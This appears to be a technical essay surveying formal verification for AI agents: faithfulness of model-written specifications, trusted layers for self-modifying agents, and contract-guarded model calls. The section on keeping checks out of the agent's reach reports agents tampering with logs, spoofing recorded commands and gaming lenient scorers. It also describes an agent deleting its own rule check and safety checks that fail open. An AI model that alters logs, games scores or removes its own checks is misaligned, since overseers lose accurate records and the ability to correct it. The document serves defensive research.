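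Spiwack recommends keeping the statements that matter apart from the thousands of lines of proof, so that any change to them stands out. *Updates* (2026) describes a project that does this, with one directory that holds only the theorem statements and separate tools that check that the proofs establish exactly those statements. A related registry lets human experts sign off on the statements without reading the proofs.

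GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype that GitHub's research group built with Microsoft Research, starts the review earlier, in plain language. It reads a team's code, asks the team questions and records the answers in an "intent artifact", with entries such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." Two reviewers must approve this document. The kit then turns whatever can be made formal into preconditions and postconditions in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and tests cover the rest. If the formal rules contradict one another, the question goes back to the team. GitHub Next wants to avoid what it calls "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification and proves something that rules out almost nothing.

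Cheng and colleagues are more sceptical of human review, which they call expensive and unreliable for machine-written specifications. Their objection is fair when people have to read hundreds of lines of formulas, but weaker when they are asked whether only administrators should get administrator tokens. Somebody still has to check that the formula matches the sentence the reviewers approved, and GitHub Next has not published measurements of how often PDD Kit gets this right.

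### How faithful are machine-written specifications?

The most encouraging figures are for short, self-contained programming problems. ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research, reports that Claude Code produced arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programming in Lean. By comparison, 81.3% passed CLEVER's own scoring, which compares each specification with a reference. The true rate may lie between these figures, because a specification can be reasonable without matching the reference, and "arguably valid" may be a generous standard.

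Results on harder material are worse. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of its graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. When frontier models wrote specifications of real distributed systems, they scored nearly 100% on syntax but around 46% on agreement with the code. Asked to specify the Etcd database's version of the Raft protocol, Claude essentially reproduced the appendix of the original Raft paper. Another study found model-written Verus specifications that accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and LLM judges missed a quarter of the failures. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the figures come from other groups' research.

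Faithfulness can be a problem in advanced mathematics too. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports that researchers compared an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, with its Lean version. In one place, the Lean version needed a stronger assumption than the written argument, so it proved a weaker result. Even a specification that compiles and has a complete proof may therefore need careful comparison with the original words.

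### What a proof costs now

Proofs now take much less effort to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in work Anthropic did with Theorem, a formal methods company. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length as 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions ran to about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction.

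The specifications came from tests that already existed. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small function that takes arbitrary bytes and hands them to the library. A fuzzer can show only that the library survived the inputs it tried. According to OpenNET, an automatic conversion turned the tests into formal specifications, roughly of this form:

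for every input x under 64 MB, the program run on x exits normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

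The guarantee covers 239 entry points, but not library code that none of them reaches. It also depends on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers and phones use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code, so the proofs don't automatically apply to them. Above all, the property is only about crashing. An XML reader that returned an empty document for every file would satisfy it. Claude proved a stronger property for the zlib code in the Linux kernel, which is that it follows the published standard for the format.

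Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the bottleneck. GitHub Next takes much the same view. The 123 libraries fit this argument well, because nobody had to work out what each library was for. "Don't crash" applies to all of them, and the existing fuzz tests showed where to start.

Spiwack's experience shows that proofs can still take a lot of resources. At a guess, they took about a hundred times as many resources to generate as the code, and they usually used up a week's allowance of tokens in under two days. The missing parts of the invariant also caused delays, since the agent would work on a proof for a long time before the mistake came to light. Spiwack would probably have finished sooner by writing the program by hand. This was one person's small project, but it suggests that the bottleneck has not moved equally far for everyone.

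One way to reduce the work of writing specifications is to reuse them. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a person writes one generator that produces the specification for every task of a certain kind, in this case translating material from the proof language Rocq into Lean. Theorem reports that this was 350 times faster than manual verification. noDiff saves effort in the same way, because a single checker works for every Dafny program. Self-modifying agents are well suited to this approach, since the hard constraints can stay the same while the code changes hundreds of times. A mistake in those constraints would also carry over to every version, so the specification deserves more effort than one written for a single program.

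## Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

A specification can stay the same through hundreds of rewrites only if the agent can't rewrite it too. Suppose a bug-fixing agent enforces "change no test files" with a function in its own source code:

```python
def allowed(patch):
    return not any(is_test(f) for f in patch.files)
```

Even if a verifier has proved that this version obeys the check, the next version can replace the second line with `return True`, perhaps because the check had blocked several correct fixes and the score rose without it.

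Let Ψ be the rule the designers wrote and Ψₙ the rule stored in version n. Each version enforces only its own Ψₙ, and nothing keeps Ψₙ equal to Ψ. A rule inside editable code is therefore a default the agent can change, not a hard constraint. Agent 114 exploited the same weakness when it removed the markers from its log.

### A result about fully rewritable programs

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, turn this observation into a corollary. They study a program that reads its own source e, simulates it for at most T steps, evaluates the record of that simulation, and writes a successor:

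e′ = M(V(f_T(e))).

Here f_T is the simulator, V is the evaluator and M is the modifier. V and M are part of the source, so a successor may have a different evaluator and modifier.

Their main theorem is that such a program can become any other program through a finite series of rewrites, and that every version before the last is still a working self-modifier. The proof constructs this series using a V that accepts everything and an M that steps through all possible strings in a spare region of the source until that region contains the text of the target program. The last rewrite outputs that text as the new program. The program can replace even the code that does the rewriting by putting a new copy in the spare region, redirecting execution to it, and overwriting the old one.

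By the corollary "No internal hard invariants", every safety rule in the source can be removed by some series of rewrites. An evaluator that rejects those rewrites gives only revocable protection, because its code is also in the source. To preserve a rule unconditionally, designers need something outside the program that the program can't write to, such as a separate runtime, hardware or an institution.

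The corollary is about what a rewritable design allows, and doesn't predict that a particular agent will drop its rules. It requires a program that can read and rewrite its entire source, and V and M are chosen for the proof. A program whose modifier always returned the source unchanged would keep its safety rule forever.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to today's language models. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no evidence that current models meet their formal conditions, since a model can't, for example, read all of its own weights while it runs. A harness comes much closer to meeting them, as Agent 114 needed only two modifications of its source code, not a search through all possible strings. The corollary doesn't cover the DGM's archive or its rule for choosing parents, which were outside the agents' reach. If the operating system denies the agent write access to a file, the theorem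 doesn't apply to that file for as long as the denial works.

### What belongs in the trusted layer

The trusted layer is everything that the agent can't change and that the designers assume is correct. For a self-modifying agent, it should contain at least the following:

| Part | What the agent could do if it could edit this part |
|---|---|
| Specification | Weaken a rule until its output complies |
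| Verifier | Make it accept code that has no proof |
| Held-out tests and data | Swap hard cases for easy ones |
| Scoring code | Award itself full marks |
| Version history and logs | Erase a failure, or the earlier version that developers would restore |
| Permissions | Give itself network access and look up the answers |
| Budget records | Reset its spending to zero |

Several small edits can together weaken the checks on an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval step for that tool. Any one of these edits might pass for an ordinary improvement. The same paper describes an investigation in which agents under evaluation had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts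 contained such spoofing, all of it small in scale. Some agents also tried to alter earlier log entries, but the investigators did not establish that any attempt succeeded. Code outside the agent should therefore write the log.

Held-out data and scoring code need protection from reading as well as editing. An agent that can read them can store the answers to the held-out cases or look for loopholes in the scorer. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) therefore requires that the agent be unable to read the evaluator's source and receive only the outcome, with both restrictions enforced from outside the agent. It finds that an existing system, CORAL, does not meet this requirement by default. A rule stops one of the agent's tools from reading the grader's private directory, but the agent also has an unrestricted shell. CORAL's optional containers prevent the agent from editing the grader but still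 let it read the grader.

The agent can usually be allowed to read the specification. An agent has to know a rule to follow it, and if the verifier requires a proof that the code obeys the rule on every input, knowing the rule helps the agent cheat only where the rule has a gap.

### Where three systems draw the line

Three systems from 2026 put this separation into practice. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves agents to prove theorems in Lean. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an agent that works on open research problems and can propose changes to its own harness. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime, written in Lean, for agents that write their own tools.

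| | Lean proof agents | Infinity Machine | L3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can change | Proof workflow, prompts, tools, the code that proposes edits | Prompts, tools, notes from past runs, the procedure for proposing edits | Its copy of its prompts, its rules for reacting to events, its own tool programs |
| Agent can't change | Lean, scoring, the rules for updating the benchmark | Scorers, private data, version history, budget, gate | Permissions, logs, budgets, the runtime |
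| Proved | Every theorem that counts as solved | Some research results, but nothing about the fixed part | Separate checks on file paths, permissions and budgets |
| Tested or assumed | Protection against tampering | Scorers and sandboxes | That the checks work together, and that the software beneath them is correct |

### Lean proof agents: rechecking every proof

The first agent in Li and colleagues' experiment asks a model for one proof, checks it once, and stops. Its descendants may add repair loops, search tools or plans. Each returns a proof and a claim about whether it succeeded. The runtime ignores the claim and runs its own Lean check on the returned proof combined with the original theorem statement.

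The runtime rejects `sorry` and `admit`, Lean's placeholders for missing proof steps. It also rejects new top-level commands, which an agent could use to prove a different theorem from the one it was given. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of its files. If that code alters a protected file, the runtime reverts or rejects the change and records it.

The 76 training problems get harder as the agents improve, but by fixed rules. If a generation's best agent solves more than 30% of them, the runtime retires up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved. The replacements come from the next difficulty level if the best agent has solved at least 70% of the current level, and otherwise from the same level. Since a harder set lowers everyone's score, the runtime runs the best agent again on the new problems and updates a coefficient c:

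c_new = c_old × r_old / r_new,

where r_old and r_new are that agent's solve rates before and after the change. (A floor of 0.1 on r_new stops the coefficient from exploding.) If the agent drops from 40% to 32%, c rises from 1 to 1.25, and a rival's 32% on the harder set counts as 40%.

After 15 generations with a changing training set, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 held-out problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics, up from 12.7% for the starting agent. With a fixed training set, the best agent solved 32.0%. This comparison somewhat favours the changing training set, because Li and colleagues tried nine agents from that run on the held-out problems and only two from the fixed one. They also did each run only once, and progress was uneven. The agent they tested from generation 9 solved only 11.9%. Despite these limits, rechecking ensures that none of these percentages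 includes a false proof, as long as Lean and the runtime work as intended.

### The Infinity Machine: scoring in a separate sandbox

Ganesan calls the editable part of the system the "genome" and the fixed part the "kernel". Anything that would let the agent change its own grade goes into the kernel.

An agent works on a problem for up to an hour in a fresh sandbox. The kernel never mounts its own code, the private data, the scorers or any credentials there, so the agent has no such files to open. CORAL's default setup, by contrast, has to stop an agent from opening files within its reach. The agent sees only a public score. When it finishes, the kernel runs the solution in a second sandbox and, if the task has hidden data, also computes a private score. Before the kernel tests a proposed change to the genome, it checks that the change affects at most 12 files, all in the genome, and that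 the kernel's own files are unchanged byte for byte.

The system attempted fourteen problems, at a cost of about $180 in model usage, and produced four results beyond the published state of the art in quantum information. None of them came from self-modification. The only self-modification it submitted to the gate raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost, so the gate rejected it. The Infinity Machine is therefore a good test of protected scoring against capable agents, but it provides little evidence about self-improvement.

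The agents gamed lenient scoring rules four times, usually within a single iteration (one round of proposals). They earned credit for outputs that fitted the wording of the rules without achieving what the rules were meant to measure, and they didn't need to touch the kernel to do this. Ganesan, the operator, reports that two of the operator-written verifiers were exploitable for a full iteration before they were fixed. Ganesan saw no attempts to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically for them. In two of the four cases, the agents openly described the loophole in their own reports, so reading those reports is an easy extra check.

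Isolating the checks also preserves any honest mistakes in them. In one run, an agent chose the problem and wrote the scorer, which the kernel then installed. The task was to sort 31 inputs with fewer than 180 comparisons, the existing record. The agent reversed the ends of the score range, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. Test cases, an auditing agent and an independent recheck all missed the error because they tested whether the verifier accepted the right solutions, but not whether the score ranked them correctly. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, so the mistake did no damage.

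### L3M: new tools without new permissions

L3M protects permissions more than scores. A person gives an agent a grant, which lists what the agent may do, such as write to one directory and fetch pages from two websites. At startup, L3M turns each permission into a token, a value that only one module of the runtime can create. Every operation on files or the network takes a token as an argument. An agent without a network token can't fetch anything, even if a malicious web page prompts the model to try.

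Agents add tools by writing small Lean programs. For example, an agent that keeps opening files one at a time to collect "TODO" comments can write a program that scans them all. The program has to declare that it reads files. If it also tried to fetch a web page without declaring that, Lean's type checker would reject it. If it declared the web access, L3M would offer the tool only to an agent with a network token. The tool therefore gives the agent a faster way to do what it could already do. *Agent libOS* (2026) follows the same principle but checks permissions when each operation runs.

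Eisenach and colleagues used Lean to prove properties of the checks that L3M runs. A path given to a file tool can't climb out of the agent's directories. An agent can't grant itself anything, and when it creates a child agent, the child's grant can't exceed its own. Budgets, which count calls to the model, follow a similar rule. When a parent lends part of its budget to its children,

(sum of the children's limits) + (what the parent has left) ≤ (the parent's original limit).

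This theorem covers one round of lending, and extending it to later loans and repayments would take further proof. The path theorem covers only the text of the path, so L3M needs a separate run-time check for symbolic links, which can point somewhere other than their names suggest.

Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that these are facts about separate checks. They argue, but have not proved, that the checks together confine a malicious program. They also assume that the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, six small C files and programs such as Git are correct. An agent can still do damage with the permissions it has, for instance by pushing a bad patch to a branch it is allowed to write to.

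### How much to fix

Tight limits can greatly reduce performance. Eisenach and colleagues gave L3M agents 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts at each. With a shell and no review of its commands, the agents solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. Without the shell, when L3M could undo each action or had limited its reach in advance, they solved 27.0%. Tools that the agents wrote for themselves accounted for about three percentage points of that. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5% with the same model and its permission checks switched off, but it has a more polished harness and its shell could reach the network, so the limits don't explain the whole gap. The evaluation did not measure whether agents improve themselves over time.

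A fixed rule can also accidentally block a line of improvement. One of Li and colleagues' agents built a searchable index of known lemmas, but the tool started another program, which the runtime forbids, so the agent crashed on nearly every task. A descendant dropped the index and solved only 13.2% of the training problems.

Other parts can be kept fixed with little loss. In *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the DGM, agents can rewrite the procedure that produces improvements, but the evaluator stays fixed, as *Beneath the Surface* (2026) notes. In one experiment, agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parent agents. Their rules came to favour promising agents, but a carefully handwritten rule produced strong agents more consistently.

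The Infinity Machine's kernel was probably too large, because it included the list of search strategies that agents receive, such as "make one safe improvement". This list can't alter a grade, but its place in the kernel meant that agents couldn't change it. On one mathematics problem, the list led some agents to do no search at all. Ganesan rewrote it by hand, and the next session improved a published bound from 12 to 10. Ganesan now plans to let the system propose new strategies through the gate.

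If the fixed part is smaller, the agent can change more of itself from one version to the next, and the designers have to trust the remaining checks to catch anything that goes wrong in the editable part. A sensible rule is to keep fixed everything that can change a verdict, a permission or a record, and let the agent edit the rest.

Permissions are difficult to set because useful work may require new ones. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that a narrow, permanent grant eventually stops a useful agent from finishing its work or produces so many requests for confirmation that people tire of them. It proposes letting permissions vary up to a limit that the agent can't change. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) also recommends grants that expire.

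### Changing the trusted layer

The reversed score shows why people need a way to correct the trusted layer. Agents can help by reporting faults, as two of Ganesan's agents did when a checking tool they had received crashed. But an agent should only be able to propose a correction, and a person should apply it.

L3M's procedure for build scripts is a good model. After a person reads and approves a script, L3M stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the script's exact bytes, where no agent can write. If anyone later edits the script, the hash no longer matches, and L3M won't run the script until a person approves it again. Designers could do the same for a specification or a scorer, so that an agent can't get approval for one version and then use another.

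Reviewers should look at a change to the specification or evaluation criteria separately from any change to the agent. If a candidate and a new scorer arrive together, nobody can tell whether the agent got better or the test got easier. Eisenach and colleagues point out that the compiler will reject an edit that breaks one of L3M's theorems but accept one that weakens the theorem's statement. They want someone other than the optimiser to control the specification and the evaluation criteria.

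Before using a new scorer, developers should test it on known cases, as they would a specification, and include two valid solutions of different quality to confirm that the better one scores higher. This comparison would have exposed the reversed score, though proving a replacement verifier trustworthy is much harder. Developers should then rescore the incumbent and any undecided candidates, because old scores may not be comparable with new ones. When Ganesan tightened the scoring for a search for planets in telescope data, the score for the same list of claims fell from 94.5 points to 30.5. Ganesan's kernel keeps each verifier's raw output, so it can apply a corrected score range without running the verifier again.

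These approvals should also be rare enough for people to take them seriously. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a reviewer who approves changes to the verifier at that rate would be a weak safeguard.

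## Attaching a contract to each model call

A verifier can prove that code obeys a rule, but not what a language model will write. The program around the model still has to rely on some property of the output. For instance, if the program uses a model to choose which file to delete, the model's answer must name a file that the program may delete.

In practice, agents often don't enforce everything they need from a model call. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model. They worked out what the surrounding program needed from each call without looking at the code, then compared that with what the code enforced. About 82% of the calls had checks both before and after, but only 5.3% met every requirement. For example, the research agent STORM asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and expects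 "Yes." or "No.", but it rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". It therefore approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case or "I can't answer that".

Programmers have long attached preconditions and postconditions to functions, a practice called design by contract. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) extended it to language models. In SEVerA, Banerjee and colleagues add a fallback response, proved to satisfy the contract, for when the model keeps breaking it. They call the combination a Formally Guarded Generative Model, or a guarded call for short.

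### The guarded call, line by line

In Python-like code, a guarded call with precondition Φ and postcondition Ψ looks like this:

```python
def guarded_call(x):              # the caller must ensure Φ(x)
    failed = ""
    for attempt in range(K):
        prompt = build_prompt(x, failed)
        y = post_process(model(prompt))
        if check(x, y):
            return y
        failed = failed_clauses(x, y)
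    return fallback(x, y)
```

1. `build_prompt` turns the input into a prompt. On the first attempt, `failed` is empty.
2. The model replies, and `post_process` extracts the part the program needs, such as the contents of a code block. It can throw away any reasoning that came first.
3. `check` evaluates Ψ on this particular x and y. If Ψ holds, the call returns y.
4. If not, `failed_clauses` lists the parts of Ψ that were false, and the next prompt includes them.
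5. After K failed attempts, the fallback runs. It calls no model, but it can use the last rejected answer as well as x. In the experiments, K was 5.

The planner LLM writes the contract, the prompt builder, the post-processing and the fallback for each call. SEVerA then validates them, generates the rest, and lets a program call a model only in this way. Although a model writes the contract, the user's own specification stays fixed, and the verifier must still prove that the whole program meets it.

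### A bounded number and an annotated program

Suppose a program needs a number between l and u, and a small neural network proposes one. The contract and fallback are:

Φ(l, u): l ≤ u.

Ψ(l, u, y): l ≤ y and y ≤ u.

fallback(l, u, y) = min(max(l, y), u).

With l = 0.5 and u = 0.8, the fallback turns a rejected 0.9 into 0.8 and a rejected 0.3 into 0.5. It always works when the precondition u ≥ l holds, because max(l, y) is at least l, so the smaller of max(l, y) and u is too. If l were 5 and u were 2, no number would satisfy Ψ.

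For the agent that adds annotations to Dafny programs, the contract is the parsing and noDiff rule from its specification. The fallback ignores the rejected answer and returns the original program p:

fallback(p, y) = p.

The proof that this satisfies Ψ requires the fact that a program never differs from itself. The verifier can't derive this fact because it treats noDiff as a black box, so the user supplies it as an axiom.

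The annotator that SEVerA produced contains three guarded calls, all with this contract and this fallback. One writes a first draft, one repairs drafts that changed the program, and one repairs drafts that failed to verify. The second call can never run, because the contract on the other two already rules out a changed program. The leftover code is harmless, and it shows that code after a guarded call doesn't need to recheck what the contract guarantees.

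### Why the model's weights don't matter

Let θ be the model's weights and G_θ the guarded call that uses them. The central theorem is that

for every θ and every input x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, G_θ(x)).

The proof is short:

1. Take any weights θ and any x for which Φ(x) holds. The loop runs at most K times and everything in it finishes, so the call returns something.
2. The code has only two return statements. If the result came from the one inside the loop, `check(x, y)` was true. Since `check` is true exactly when Ψ holds, the result satisfies Ψ.
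3. Otherwise, the result came from the fallback. Before the program ever ran, the verifier proved that Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, fallback(x, y)) for every x and every y, so the result satisfies Ψ whatever the last rejected answer was.
4. Neither case used any fact about θ, so the conclusion holds for every θ.

Step 2 depends on `check` being right. Each basic clause of Ψ is a call to ordinary functions, which `check` runs to get true or false. It then combines the results with "and", "or" and "not", as the formula does. The checker is therefore sound and complete, meaning that it accepts an output exactly when the output satisfies Ψ.

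Fine-tuning changes only θ, so it can change the model's answers and how often the fallback runs, but it can't break the contract. The same is true if someone replaces the model or if it follows instructions hidden in a malicious web page. This is an advantage over relying on the model's good behaviour. Weng and colleagues tried to exploit 58 faulty checks with a real model, and 22 never triggered. In 15 of those 22, the model or its provider's safety layer had declined to produce the harmful value, so a different model might not have stopped the attack.

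### What the guarantee requires

Ψ must be something a program can compute for one input and one output, so it can't quantify over an infinite range. `check` can test a rule for every tool call in a list, because a function can loop over a finite list, but it can't test whether a drug's level stays between 0 and 1 at every future time. Even without infinite ranges, a designer may want a check that code can't compute. When Weng and colleagues patched the 38 faults they had managed to trigger, the original attack failed every time, but only 23 of the faults were completely closed. Some of the others needed a judgement about meaning that no pattern could supply.

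Dafny also checks that the code around the model terminates. The proof treats the model as a function that always returns something, but a real provider can time out, so an implementation should count a missing reply as a failed attempt.

The axioms have to be true, and SEVerA doesn't prove them. In the customer service task, the fallback hands the conversation to a person. Its proof uses the axiom that a handover complies with company policy at any point in any conversation. If a company allowed handovers only after an identity check, the axiom would be false and the fallback could violate the policy it is meant to follow.

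Finally, the verifier has to find a proof for the fallback within its time limit. This is usually easy, since most of these fallbacks are one line long.

### How often the fallback runs

Banerjee and colleagues measured how often the fallback supplied the final output and how well a program would do using only the fallback. HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench are sets of Dafny programs to annotate, GSM-Symbolic contains school maths problems, and τ²-bench simulates customer service.

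| Benchmark | Fallback | Final outputs from the fallback | Score of the fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | Answer "0" | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| HumanEvalDafny | Return the original program | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | Return the original program | 7.9% | 29.3% |
| τ²-bench retail | Hand over to a person | 15.6% | 5.2% |
| τ²-bench airline | Hand over to a person | 21.6% | 5.4% |

The fallback alone is nearly useless except on DafnyBench, where many programs verify without new annotations. How often the agent uses the fallback matters most for customer service, since an airline using this agent would need staff to handle about one conversation in five. Some of these test sets are very small. GSM-Symbolic has fewer than 50 problems, so 2.1% is a single problem, and the airline figure represents about eight conversations.

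Five attempts help less than one might expect. A single plain call to the same model broke the rule on 10.3% of DafnyBench programs. If every attempt failed independently at that rate, all five would fail about once in 86,000 programs, but the fallback supplied 7.9% of the outputs. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it suggests that the model fails repeatedly on the same programs.

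Telling the model what went wrong should help with exactly those cases. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues ran HumanEvalDafny with and without the list of failed clauses in the next prompt:

| | Fallback rate | Programs annotated successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 9.1% | 88.8% |
| With feedback | 5.1% | 97.0% |

The fallback rate fell by four percentage points, while success rose by about eight, so fewer fallbacks can explain at most half of the improvement. The rest is harder to explain because the contract covers only whether the program stayed the same, and the feedback contains nothing about why a proof failed. With about 100 test programs and only one benchmark, some of the gain may be chance. Feedback adds little overhead and is probably worth having, but this experiment doesn't show how much it helps.

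### Constrained decoding

A guarded call checks an answer once it is complete, while constrained decoding enforces a grammar as the model generates the answer. A model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the probability of each possible token. At each step, a constrained decoder sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the rest before the next token is selected. This avoids generating a whole answer that then has to be rejected as malformed.

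Constrained decoding changes the relative probabilities of the permitted answers. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which the output is five binary digits, and a string that starts with 0 can continue only with 0. The grammar then permits 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to all 32 strings. Sampling strings and rejecting the invalid ones gives each valid string probability 1/17. A constrained decoder, however, picks 0 as the first digit half the time and then has to complete the string as 00000, so that string has probability 1/2 and each of the others has 1/32.

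Rejection can also use up all five attempts. Here each attempt fails with probability 15/32, so this happens about 2.3% of the time. If only one answer in a hundred were valid, it would happen 95% of the time, and the program would usually run on its fallback. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) makes such failures less frequent by first training a model to satisfy the constraint more often, then rejecting whatever still fails. SEVerA can do something similar by rewarding a model in training for meeting its contracts.

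Banerjee and colleagues overstate the limits of constrained decoding when they argue that it works only on open models and only for rules about syntax. OpenAI and other providers offer it for their closed models, though often only for the data format JSON, as Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *The Format Tax*. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) applies it to the correctness of programs as well as their grammar. But the same paper reports that a constrained model can get stuck in endless repetition, for instance by writing spaces forever in a JSON file, where every step is legal but the program never gets a usable answer.

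A more serious objection is that a strict grammar leaves the model no room to reason before it answers. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *CRANE*. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation per token. If the grammar permits only a one-token "yes" or "no", the model can't solve some problems that it could solve by writing out intermediate steps, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a large network (assuming, as most theorists do, that two complexity classes differ). They therefore let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. A guarded call does the same, because `check` runs only on what `post_process` extracts.

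With that remedy in place, constrained decoding looks fairly harmless. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt and output format the same and found that constrained models matched or beat unconstrained ones. They also proved that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the grammar permits that answer and always leaves at least one token to choose. This holds in the five-digit example, where every string has probability 1/32 without constraints and masking leaves each valid string at 1/32 or higher. But rejection gives each of the 17 valid strings probability 1/17, which is higher than masking gives 16 of them.

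Lee and colleagues found that most of the accuracy lost to structured output comes from asking for a format in the prompt. Across six open models, this lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for the decoder's restrictions. Most of the newer closed models they tried lost almost nothing, although *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on hard competition maths. Guarded calls are also subject to this loss, since their prompts ask for formats too.

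In the one direct comparison, guarded calls did only slightly better. On GSM-Symbolic, with the same model and no fine-tuning, SEVerA solved 53.2% of the problems and CRANE 44.7%, a difference of about four problems. SEVerA's answers always followed the grammar. CRANE broke it on 2.1% of problems because it guarantees only that each partial answer is the beginning of a valid one. SEVerA also used fewer tokens per problem (595 against 1,413), but mostly because its prompt was shorter rather than because of how it enforces the grammar.

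Designers can use both methods. Where a provider offers constrained decoding, it can make each attempt more likely to pass, while the check and fallback still provide the guarantee.

### When there is no safe default

A simple fallback program must always be able to meet the contract, so the contract can't require much. For example, no simple fallback could make every Dafny program verify, so the annotator's contract doesn't require verification, and the score measures it instead. The maths contract has to accept "0". Someone could mistake that "0" for a real answer, so a guarded call should also report whether its fallback ran.

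For some tasks, even a modest rule has no obvious fallback. Suppose an agent is halfway through converting a database to a new layout when every attempt at the next step fails. Applications can't read a half-converted database, and no simple program can finish the job. The designer can sometimes create a safe default in advance, in this case by backing up the database before the first step and restoring the backup if the model fails.

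Where that isn't possible, Banerjee and colleagues suggest raising an error for the surrounding program to handle, and training the model to make such errors rare. They have not tested this. The guarantee would become weaker:

for every θ and every input x: Φ(x) ⇒ the call raises an error, or Ψ(x, G_θ(x)).

The code that made the call must then find a safe response. If it can't, the error moves up again, until some part of the program can stop safely or ask a person. The verifier would have to prove that this always happens. Filtering, which discards bad outputs, lacks such a proof. If the filter rejects everything, the program has no output and no defined next step.

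Programmers often handle failed model calls badly. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a policy. Weng and colleagues found that the check allows the action if the reply is empty, if the code can't parse it, or if the request fails. Two later safeguards would block the action on an error, but they don't trigger because the check has already turned the failure into an ordinary approval. Weng and colleagues found similar faults in 30 of the 40 agents they examined. Any design that raises errors should therefore keep them distinct from answers and refuse the action by default.

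## Proving the whole program before tuning it

A guarded call always meets its contract, but the code around it can still spoil the result. Suppose a program uses a guarded call to annotate a Dafny program, receives a compliant answer, and then deletes the last line to save space. The output breaks the user's rule even though every model call met its contract. The specification must therefore be proved for the whole program, and SEVerA searches for that proof before it trains anything.

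### Four stages and a loop

In the October 2026 version of SEVerA, Banerjee and colleagues divide the work into four stages. (Versions from earlier in the year had three, because they treated the first two as one.)

1. Ideation. The planner LLM reads the task, the specification and a library of functions, and defines the guarded calls it wants to use. SEVerA then checks each definition.
2. Search. The planner writes a complete program that uses those calls. It has to write in a small part of Dafny with numbers, strings, lists, conditions, loops and function calls.
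3. Verification. Dafny's own tools check that the program parses, terminates and satisfies the specification. About each guarded call, the verifier knows only the contract. If it finds no proof within its time limit, the planner receives the error and tries again.
4. Learning. SEVerA translates the verified program into Python and tunes the weights of the models it calls, so as to raise the reward on the training set D. It skips this stage when it has no access to the weights, as with Anthropic's Claude models.

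SEVerA adds the finished agent to a pool, then runs the best agent so far on D and collects the examples on which it did badly. For each of these, the planner receives the input, the agent's output and the error message, and writes a sentence or two about what went wrong and how to fix it. Those notes go into the prompt for the next candidate, along with the previous program and its score. In these experiments, SEVerA stops after ten iterations and returns the agent in the pool with the highest reward on D.

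A program enters SEVerA's pool only if it has a proof. A proven program with a poor score still enters, and SEVerA will return it if it finds nothing better.

### Recovering a square root

One of the tasks is symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits noisy measurements. In the paper's main example, the measurements come from the function √(1.23 · max(x, 0)). SEVerA doesn't know this function, but it does know two lower bounds:

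Φ(x): x ≥ 0.

Ψ(x, f(x)): if x ≤ 1, then f(x) ≥ x^0.8; and if x ≥ 1, then f(x) ≥ √x.

The reward is higher when the squared error on the measurements is smaller. For the formula's constants, the planner uses the bounded-number call described earlier, in which a small neural network makes the proposal.

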